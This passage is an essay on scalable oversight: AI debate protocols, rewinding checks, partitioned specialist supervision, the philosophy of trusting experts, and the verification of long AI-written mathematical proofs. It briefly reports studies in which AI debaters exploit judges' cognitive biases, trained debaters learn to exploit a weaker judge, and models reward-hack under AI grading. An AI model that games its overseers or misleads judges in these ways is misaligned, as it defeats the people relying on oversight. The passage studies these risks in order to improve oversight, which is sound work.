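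In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument containing an error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, picks a suitable number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can run a test that shows the number isn't prime, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But she can't reliably say which one unless she can factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that her test must contain a mistake, and that he can't locate it either.

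A judge might see through this trick, because a proof that the test works is far easier to check than a claim about factors. The honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In both cases, the judge saw a long argument, one debater who said that an error was unlikely, and another who said that there was probably one somewhere. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 steps at random will find it only 2 percent of the time.

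Even an honest argument is hard to judge with confidence if it has many steps. If a judge is 99 percent sure of each step in a correct 30-step argument, and mistakes are independent, the judge can be only about 74 percent sure that every step is right.

Barnes and Christiano think experts are often right to be confident in conclusions they couldn't justify in steps a layperson can follow. A radiologist may recognise that a shadow is harmless because she has seen thousands like it. Arguing before a judge who has seen none, she might lose to a colleague whose opinion is worse but easier to argue for. *FindTheFlaws* raises a similar worry that training a model to win debates could teach it to choose the answer that is easiest to defend over the one most likely to be right.

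*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

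In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could assign middling probabilities to the two claims about factors. To beat him, Alice would have to know which probability was too low, but she can't factor the number either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has.

Under this protocol, however, Alice can lose with a correct argument. To be sure of winning, she needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes to the probabilities of its parts. For example, a programmer who wants colleagues to accept a large change should offer many overlapping tests rather than a chain of reasoning that fails if any step is wrong. The protocol therefore rejects true claims for which Alice can find only fragile arguments. Nobody knows how many hard questions have stable arguments. Three of the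 paper's authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by the way that version defined stability.

Debate also assumes that one of the two systems is truthful, and people may have no grounds for trusting either. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, avoid this assumption by using a single AI system and a saved copy of its state. The checker asks a question, restores the saved copy and asks another, so the system can't adjust its new answer to fit the previous one. The method only suits computations whose result would still hold if a small share of the answers were wrong. In a trial where an image classifier replaced human judgement, the checker needed about 76 of the classifier's answers, while the largest computation used 67 million.

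### Debates with human judges

Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) ran debates about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser. Elasky and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks when the judge can see the story, so some of it probably came from the debaters' quotations. Such quotations help a reader who is short of time, but the results are weaker evidence that debate helps a reader who lacks the training to understand the text.

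Researchers at New York University tried to test debate with judges who lacked a skill the models had. They hired five people who couldn't program and showed them a short program, an input and two possible outputs. The judges had to say which output was correct, with the help of either two opposing models or one model arguing for an output chosen at random. They could also search the web, but on average they opened less than one page per session. The researchers gave up after two pilots of 20 sessions each. On easy programs the models argued too badly for the wrong output, partly because developers had trained them not to mislead people, and on hard programs they made mistakes on both sides. Judges also did so well with a single model that debate had little room to improve their results. The pilots are not evidence against debate, because they never tested it against a model that could argue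 skillfully for a wrong answer, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

Newer models argue better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and collected 507 decisions from people recruited online. The questions concerned unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate or questioning a single adviser:

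| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several judges, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A debate that merely left judges guessing between the two options would have added almost 9 of the 16 points, because the judges who read debates began below the 50 percent expected from chance. Their final accuracy of 57.6 percent is much too low to certify an answer. Confident judgements were more reliable: in a larger sample that included judges from the group sessions, 61 percent of all judgements after a debate were right, compared with 75 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of judgements were that confident, so a judge who answered only at that level would say "I don't know" most of the time.

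*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of claims about COVID-19, reports that people who read debates were right 70.1 percent of the time, while models assigned particular human backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time. But models are not reliable substitutes for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall may have been due to chance.

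Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, another 2026 study, some debaters used arguments built around a known bias. Judges sided with these debaters in 121 of 196 debates (62 percent), and none of the types of reasoning the judges described protected them from such arguments.

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, which could then answer questions without a debate each time. There is some early support for this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate were less prone to earn high marks without doing the task properly than models given standard training by an AI grader. In another recent experiment, which Carro and colleagues cite, debaters trained against a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned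 to exploit the judge. Even if such training works well, a non-expert who reads the finished answer has no disputed step to settle, so she has to trust the training.

### Specialists who only rule things out

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can judge the answer. A cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that the patient's heart isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right, even if nobody knows the right answers.

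Each question has *K* options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask her only whether the option in her field is correct. If she says no, she has ruled out one option.

Let *A* be the system's accuracy, and let *h* be the share of these questions on which it chose the very option that the specialist ruled out. The system can do this only when it is wrong, which has probability 1 − *A*. There are *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so she hits the system's choice with probability 1/(*K* − 1):

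h = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives:

A = 1 − (K − 1)h

If each question has four options and the system chose the ruled-out option on 50 of 1,000 questions, *h* is 0.05 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. The system was probably wrong on about 150 questions.

The estimate depends on specialists ruling out the wrong options evenly. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this, provided the specialists answer correctly. A hospital might instead send each case to whichever specialist seems most relevant, so tempting wrong options would come up more often. Or it might let specialists volunteer a "no" when they felt sure, which would favour options so unlikely that the system would rarely choose them. The table uses illustrative figures to show what could happen with a system whose true accuracy is 0.85 on four-option questions.

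| How specialists rule out options | h | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, as the method requires | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Tempting options more often, hitting half of the system's errors | 0.075 | 0.775 |
| Unlikely options more often, hitting a tenth of the system's errors | 0.015 | 0.955 |
| Evenly, but 2% of the options they rule out are actually right | 0.066 | 0.80 |

The last row may be the most worrying, because random selection doesn't prevent it. The formula multiplies the specialists' error rate by *K* − 1, so with 16 options, the same 2 percent error rate would lower the estimate to about 0.60.

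For an equally precise estimate, the method also needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many questions as an ordinary answer key, where *K* is the number of answer options and *A* is the system's accuracy. With four options and an accuracy of 0.85, that is about 3.4 times as many. On a Japanese test that asks which of 16 industries a financial report comes from, the system's accuracy was only about 20 percent, so researchers would need about 71 times as many.

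When Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical exam questions, it gave an accuracy figure of 92.7 percent, the same as the full answer key gave. But they generated the specialists' replies from that key, so the match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how reliable real cardiologists would be. The method also works only for questions that are multiple-choice or can be made so. Locating a fault in a large online service might qualify, if each team of engineers can say whether the fault is in its own component.

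Even a perfect estimate of the system's record gives the patient only a useful value for the prior chance *p*. Someone still has to examine his scan to check the answer he was given.

### Testing the person on the last step

All three kinds of help depend on the person being able to do the step that is left. The reader of the trial summary has to find a number on page 3, the judge of the counting game has to divide 91 by 7, and the cardiologist has to recognise when the heart is not the cause. The help fails when the remaining step is also hard for the person, as when two models disagree about how a shadow looks.

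Elasky and colleagues suggest asking, before relying on a critic, whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge will check its claims. The same test would work for human judges. A hospital or law firm could show its staff real and invented criticisms of answers whose correctness it already knows, and count how many of each kind they accept.

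## How a non-expert can choose which expert to believe

When the remaining step is too hard for a non-expert, she can ask an expert to do it, but then she has to judge the expert instead of the answer. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a layman can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. Applied to the patient with the shadow in his lung, the argument has four steps:

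1. The radiologist has evidence that the shadow is harmless, so she has good reasons to believe it.
2. The patient doesn't have this evidence. He may be unable to gather it, weigh it or even understand it.
3. However, he has good reasons to believe that the radiologist has good reasons. For example, he knows that she trained for years and has studied his scan.
4. So he has good reasons to believe that the shadow is harmless.

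A critic could accept the first three steps and reject the last. Hardwig replied that most beliefs in a complex society would then be irrational, because nobody can check more than a few of them, and that people would become less rational as their society learned more.

He admitted that the patient's reasons are odd, because they show that the radiologist knows what she is talking about but add nothing to the medical case. A chain of people who trust one another must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. If a company's staff vouch for an answer only because an AI system gave it, no person in the chain has weighed the evidence.

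Hardwig also concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. If the patient reads about lungs for an evening and overrules the radiologist, he replaces a good judgement with a worse one. He can raise objections, but she has to decide whether they are any good. He may still refuse to defer if he has reason to think she is lying, has something to gain or is covering for a colleague.

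One objection is that this is trust, not knowledge. Hardwig imagined a leading physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He could check her credentials, but he had no idea what a quark was, so it seems strange to say that he would know this fact about it. He replied that scientists are often in much the same position. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a particular number in it had been worked out. If knowing a result requires having all the evidence for it, nobody knows what that paper reports. Hardwig left his readers to decide whether people can know such things "vicariously" or whether only the group knows them.

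### When two experts disagree

Hardwig had little to offer a layman whose experts disagree. If he can't rank them, he must suspend judgement or choose on some non-rational basis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic. He compared the layman to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman listed five sources of similar evidence about experts:

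- the arguments they give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The experts' arguments are hard to use because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only specialists can assess. If one doctor says that the smooth edge of the shadow makes cancer unlikely, the patient can't judge whether the edge is smooth or whether a smooth edge makes cancer unlikely. Goldman thought the patient could still learn something from watching the doctors argue. If one doctor answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

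This source is worth very little when the expert is an AI system, which can answer almost any objection fluently whether or not it is right. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about fluent legal answers in *Legal Research Bench*, which tested 13 AI models on 413 legal research questions written by practising US attorneys. The attorneys' reference answers averaged 536 words, while one leading model's answers averaged about 2,320.

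### What a second opinion adds

An expert isn't always more credible for having more colleagues behind him, though many people would choose on that basis. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

The odds formula shows why. If a second expert approves an answer that the first has already approved, her approval multiplies the odds again by:

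chance that she approves a right answer the first expert approved / chance that she approves a wrong answer the first expert approved

Suppose the first expert is the one from the earlier calculations, whose approval raised the odds from 4:1 to 36:1. The table uses illustrative figures to show what a second expert's approval adds.

| Second expert | Approves right answers the first approved | Approves wrong answers the first approved | Odds after both approvals |
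|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 36 |
| Copies the first 80% of the time, at random | 80% | 80% | 36 |
| Checks, but shares many blind spots | 90% | 60% | 54 |
| Judges independently | 90% | 10% | 324 |

A second expert who sometimes disagrees with the first may still add no evidence. Her agreement is evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong. Goldman described two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach her view independently, such as through her own experiment, or she may test the first expert's reasons against objections he never considered. A small group of experts who work like this can deserve more trust than a large group who don't.

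Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent experts is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose her guru carefully may be an exception to the principle. For example, if she follows only doctors who have often been right, the fact that she follows a particular doctor is some evidence that the doctor is reliable. The formula allows for this, because she would then be less likely to agree with a doctor who makes many mistakes.

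Asking several AI models raises the same problem, because they tend to fail on the same questions. In Drozdov's test, the correlation between the models' results on a question was 0.40, where 0 would mean the results were unrelated and 1 that the models always succeeded or failed together. About 73 percent of all answers were not fully correct. Roughly calculated, when one model failed on a question, another also failed about 84 percent of the time.

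Some of this clustering arises only because some questions were harder than others, and the clustering doesn't show that the models gave the same wrong answers. But when two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer. Models can also share a bias. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that grades teaching videos and ran it with models from two companies. Both models rated factual accuracy too high, by 0.83 and 0.66 points on a five-point scale.

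### Credentials and interests

A third party's appraisal, such as a degree, is another form of agreement. Goldman points out that examiners grant a degree when they judge that the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the people who award it, and people in a field with poor methods can award credentials too.

For an AI system, the closest equivalent is probably a score on an independent test. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products, and that using one model to grade another doesn't solve this, since two models may both rate an answer as balanced when a specialist would not. Most of them work at Forum AI, which builds tests based on expert judgement, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it still seems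 right.

An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a non-expert to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. But someone who has two conflicting reports and no other way to choose between them should trust the independent one more.

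A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice. For example, researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and the colleagues a non-expert might ask about them would have the same incentive.

The company that sells an AI system has an interest in how reliable it appears, even though the system itself has no salary to protect. Training on users' approval can also bias the system's answers. Asking the system whether it is biased would not settle the question, because its reply comes from the same training.

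### The eclipse in Santa Fe

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five sources. They seem unusable at first, because a layman who can't tell whether an expert's answers are right can't count how often she has been right.

His solution was that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (laymen can assess it too) at another. For example, only someone with specialist knowledge can assess today whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on the day, anyone there can look up and see. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must know something that other people don't, especially if there were too many possible answers for lucky guesses. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Once a few experts have proved themselves, a layman also has some reason to trust the people they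 train and recommend.

An AI system is easier to test in this way than a person. A hospital could give it a thousand old scans of patients whose later health is known, and count its mistakes the same day. The result would be a good estimate of the prior chance *p* for similar scans, but it may not apply to harder ones.

Legal Research Bench shows how much AI models' accuracy can vary between legal questions. Each question came with a list of criteria that a correct answer had to meet. On questions with up to six criteria, 41.8 percent of the models' answers met all of them and cited valid sources, compared with 15.2 percent on questions with thirteen or more. Accuracy also varied by field of law, with 44.2 percent of answers fully correct in health law and 14.9 percent in family law.

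Suppose a law firm wants odds of 9 (90 percent confidence) that an answer is correct before relying on it. For the shorter questions, the odds start at about 0.72, so the firm needs a reviewer whose *s*/*f* is about 12.5. For the longer ones, the odds start at about 0.18, so it needs an *s*/*f* of about 50. If the firm tested the system only on shorter questions, it would badly underestimate how careful its reviewer has to be on longer ones.

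Partial credit on a test can also make a track record look better than it is. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned about 85 percent of the available points but got only 42.9 percent of the questions fully right. A client who follows advice that omits one exception to a rule may lose the case, even if the rest of the advice is right.

Non-experts can never check some answers, even after they see the outcome. For example, if an AI system recommends one of two treatments, the patient may recover without learning whether the other would have worked better.

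### Fields that only experts can judge

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen (2020) discusses fields where outsiders have no way to test an expert's skill. He says, for example, that he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. By contrast, an axe-thrower can prove her skill by hitting a target. Aeronautical engineers don't each need to give a demonstration, because planes rarely crash, and that is a reason to trust the whole field and the licences it awards.

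Outsiders can sometimes judge experts in one field by the results of a neighbouring field. Few people can assess particle physics, but anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. The engineers who build reactors rely on particle physicists, so working reactors are indirect evidence that the physicists know their subject.

Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to another field that has one. Morality and the appreciation of art are likely examples. Someone with poor moral judgement will tend to choose bad advisers because their advice sounds right to him, and the advice will make his judgement worse. This can happen even if he is honest and tries hard. A person who asks several chatbots for moral advice and keeps the one that seems wisest runs the same risk.

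Nguyen allows that there may be no perfect islands. Number theory may be becoming less isolated, since outsiders can use a proof assistant to check proofs written in its language. But many ordinary requests to AI systems, such as asking whether a poem is any good, are close to being islands.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful about science. She asks how a democracy can base its policies on research that most citizens can't assess. She argues that they don't need to assess it, as long as they can reliably judge whether trustworthy experts agree. She sets out criteria for judging this and applies them to the claim that humans are warming the planet. In her view, anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily do the same. But she notes that surveys found a gap between scientific and public opinion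 on the subject, so many people either hadn't made this check or hadn't accepted the result.

Anderson's approach should work for an AI system's claims about well-studied subjects, because the user can look up what specialists have concluded. It can't help with a new proof or one patient's scan, since there is no consensus to look up.

### How often experts are wrong

Even if a non-expert finds a suitable expert, the expert's verdict may be unreliable. Drozdov and colleagues asked three attorneys to judge 341 narrow points, each about whether an AI answer met a single criterion. They report that the attorneys matched the majority verdict on 83.4 percent of these points, although a table in their paper gives this figure as the agreement between pairs of attorneys.

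With three attorneys and two possible verdicts, at least two always agree, so the average match with the majority can't fall below 67 percent. If 83.4 percent is that average, the attorneys were split on about half of the points. If it is the average agreement between pairs, they were split on about a quarter. Either rate of disagreement is high for trained lawyers who had a written list of what to look for.

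An AI judge, GPT-5.4, assessed the same points. If we treat the attorneys' majority as correct, the published error rates imply that the judge approved about 90 percent of the points that were met and 17 percent of those that were not. Its approval would multiply the odds that a point was met by about 5. But some of its apparent errors may have been the majority's mistakes.

The EduPanel study comes closer to measuring how experts review an AI system's work. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience saw the system's scores for teaching videos, for qualities such as accuracy and pacing, and rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had replaced some scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on the five-point scale. The participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not that some errors were planted.

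They caught 44 percent of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct scores. If we count every score they didn't object to as approved, *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.56:

s / f = 0.90 / 0.56 ≈ 1.6

If 80 percent of a system's answers are right, approval from such an expert raises the chance that an answer is right from 80 to about 87 percent. If only 30 percent are right, approval raises the chance from 30 to about 41 percent. So approval from these experts is about as informative as approval from the imaginary non-expert in the earlier calculations.

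This is a small study of 12 videos, and scores for teaching quality are partly a matter of opinion. Before the participants saw the system's scores, their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One researcher decided which scores were correct, with some help from the system's own comments. The count also treats a neutral rating as approval, which makes *f* higher than it would be if neutral ratings had led to a second look. Clear written standards may help. In Goldfarb's study, pairs of specialists who used them to judge AI news answers reached agreement of about 0.7 to 0.8.

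But experts can agree and still be wrong. One of the videos explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and wrongly said that DNA is copied after the division has begun. All twelve participants, who were experienced teachers, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI system detected the mistake. The teachers had not copied one another, but they may all have lacked the same knowledge of biology, and one reported not knowing enough to judge. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore ask an expert on the particular point, because even experienced teachers may not know it well.

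The participants also noticed larger errors more often, catching 55 percent of planted scores that were four points off but only 29 percent of those two points off. For the smaller errors, a participant's approval multiplied the odds that a score was correct by only about 1.3.

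## Why expert reading fails on long arguments

An expert who reads a long proof has many chances to miss an error, and one error can ruin the proof. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so even a proof can only make its conclusion highly probable to its readers. He observed that a mathematician trusts a new proof more each time he goes over it, more still when his friends approve of it, and most when scholars generally accept it.

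Hume added that merchants set out their books in a way that makes mistakes easier to spot, as well as relying on their accountant's skill, which guarantees less the longer the account is.

He then argued that our judgement of our own reliability is also fallible, as is our judgement of that judgement, and that these repeated doubts would by themselves reduce any belief to nothing. That conclusion is doubtful, because we can underestimate our reliability as well as overestimate it. But his simpler point about length is sound, and we can quantify it.

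### A thousand steps

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, the author gets each one right with a probability of 99.9 percent, and mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that the proof contains no mistake is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose a second reader catches nine errors in ten and the author repairs them. The error rate falls to 1 in 10,000 steps, and the chance that no mistake is left rises to:

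0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90

The table shows how much this depends on the length of the proof and on the second reader.

| Steps | Author alone | Second reader catches half of the errors | Second reader catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

A third reader would help too, but probably less than the second, because errors that two people missed are likely to be the hardest to see.

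By this arithmetic, many long proofs in mathematics journals should be wrong, yet mathematicians have built on them for decades and seldom had to give up an important result. Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, offered an explanation in *Reliability of mathematical inference* (2021). Mathematicians divide proofs into smaller results that can stand alone, rather than writing long chains of unrelated steps. They also test these results on examples and look for other routes to the same conclusion. This makes many errors visible. If part of a proof claims that a formula always gives an even number, a reader who tries a small case and gets 7 knows that something is wrong, even if she hasn't found the faulty line. Errors are also easier to repair, because the main idea often still works when one step fails.

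Avigad's reply seems right about proofs that people write for each other. It means the figures in the table are too pessimistic when the proof is well organised and the reader knows the field. But they may not be too pessimistic for a manuscript whose structure no reader can make out.

Even a flawed proof may have a true conclusion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg separated the two questions in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which is about very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If physicists calculate that the chance of this is one in a billion, but one such calculation in 1,000 has a serious flaw, the flaw is a much bigger worry than the billionth. A stated probability is no better than the argument behind it. For a claim *X* and an argument *A* in its favour:

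P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

If a mathematical proof is sound, its conclusion is certainly true, so the first factor is 1. The unread proof of 1,000 steps has a 37 percent chance of being sound. If half of all theorems with flawed proofs are true anyway, the chance that this theorem is true is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 68 percent. A mathematician could reasonably bet on the theorem even though its proof probably contains a mistake.

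### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 and submitted it to *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The proof consisted of hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees could not certify it as a whole, according to The Indian Express, which draws on Kevin Hartnett's book *The Proof in the Code*.

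The journal had appointed twelve referees, who ran a seminar on the proof. In 2003 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and could not certify the proof, then or in the future. He explained that they were 99 percent certain because each of the many individual statements they had checked had turned out to be correct, in some cases only after weeks of work.

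The referees were about as sure of the proof they checked as James Maynard would later be of the Riemann proof, and they had spent far more effort on checking. But checking a sample gives limited certainty about the whole. If they had picked 300 statements at random and found no errors, they could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 statements was wrong. A proof with 5,000 statements could still contain dozens of errors.

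The journal published a shorter version of the proof in 2005. By then Hales had decided to have a computer check every step, a project he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

### First Proof

Twelve specialists were willing to spend years checking a single proof of Kepler's conjecture. AI systems can now produce a finished-looking proof for almost any problem someone gives them. In February 2026 the organisers of First Proof published ten questions from their own research whose answers nobody had made public. Their paper, *First Proof* (2026), describes the test as covering only the last and best-defined stage of research, in which mathematicians already know what they want to prove.

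The organisers had first tried the questions on commercial models, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink. According to The Sociable, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but experts judged only two correct. Some solutions that other people sent in also looked credible at first, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the organisers released the answers, according to Scientific American. OpenAI, which had been wrongly confident in one of its own proofs, acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

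There is no official score for February. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers explain that they did not grade those solutions and used the round to design a stricter one, which they ran from March to June. This time at least two specialists refereed each submission. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by the developers of one of the four systems in that round, gives the verdicts on its solutions:

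| | Solutions produced | Upheld by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' own trial, February | 10 | 2 |
| ProofCouncil, second batch | 9 | 6, with at most minor revisions |

The referees rejected two of ProofCouncil's other three solutions and found partial progress in the third. The two rounds used different systems and problems, so the table does not measure progress exactly.

These counts give a rough value for the prior chance *p* that such a proof is correct. Approval from the expert in the earlier calculations raises that chance to about 69 percent if two proofs in ten are correct, and to about 95 percent if six in nine are.

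Experts don't always agree about these proofs either. For *RMA* (2026), a paper on another AI system, at least three mathematicians judged solutions to each February problem without knowing which system had written them. A solution counted as correct only if all of them accepted it, and as inconclusive if they disagreed. This rule keeps wrong proofs out, but it also misses some correct ones. If three experts each recognise a correct proof 90 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, it misses about 27 percent of correct proofs.

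### 722 manuscripts at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Most of the work came from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus where there should have been a minus, or the reverse), according to its record of corrections, described in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and replace an obsolete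 citation.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

The three withdrawals show a weakness in the kind of structure Avigad describes. Reusing one result in several proofs saves work and gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but only if they read the proofs before building on them. Here one wrong sign led to the withdrawal of all three manuscripts. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof.

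Withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or about 2.4 percent of the release. Nobody had read most of the manuscripts by then, so the number with errors was unknown. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suspected that more errors would turn up and thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof. The Indian Express counted 300 with a Lean proof among the remaining 719, so somebody would have to read the other 419.

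Many mathematicians who tried to read the manuscripts found them very difficult. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague had looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the ones he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better.

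An editor who rejects an unreadable paper protects the journal's readers, but the rejection is little evidence that the result is wrong, because the editor would presumably have rejected a correct proof written in the same style.

### The Yang-Mills proof

Later that October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang-Mills theory that was too long for this sort of quick decision. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists, meaning it can be put on a rigorous footing, and that it has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. According to a statement quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its model had written the proof in September, but the company waited until a Lean version was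 complete because of the proof's "length and complexity".

OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, and on November 10 it declared itself satisfied. Its members had checked that the statement in the Lean version, about a million lines of code, matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had not reached their view by following the written argument, which, they said, "we do not claim to fully understand". They relied on a formal check for the steps and on their own judgement for what the steps proved.

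They could hardly have done otherwise. At ten steps per page, the manuscript would have 11,470 steps. If the author and the better of the two second readers in the table checked them all, the chance that no mistake remained would be only about 32 percent.

Withholding a proof until someone has checked it prevents other people from finding errors, although after the October release there is an obvious attraction in saving them from reading something that may be wrong. OpenAI's own mathematical advisory group called for the details to be released immediately. The delay also achieved little once the Lean code was public. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* describes how, within hours, other groups were using AI agents to reconstruct a written proof from the code. Later in November the committee released the manuscript, citing the controversy.

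The same post argues that OpenAI has not solved the first part of the prize problem, because the official description accepts the weak kind of existence the model proved only if the proof also establishes further properties. This objection could be right even if all 1,147 pages contain no mistakes. Only people who know what a solution was meant to prove can settle it.

### When reading is no longer enough

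A long proof can still be checked. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that for First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, the organisers chose problems they could solve in at most twelve pages. If a twelve-page proof has ten steps a page, an author and a good second reader would leave it free of mistakes about 99 percent of the time. A longer proof needs more readers, or a structure that lets each reader check one part without holding the rest in mind. Hales's proof was long, and its referees, though unusually devoted, ran out of patience and gave up.

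Volume uses up patience in a different way. Suppose it takes an expert a week of 40 hours to referee one of the October results that have no Lean proof:

419 results × 40 hours = 16,760 hours

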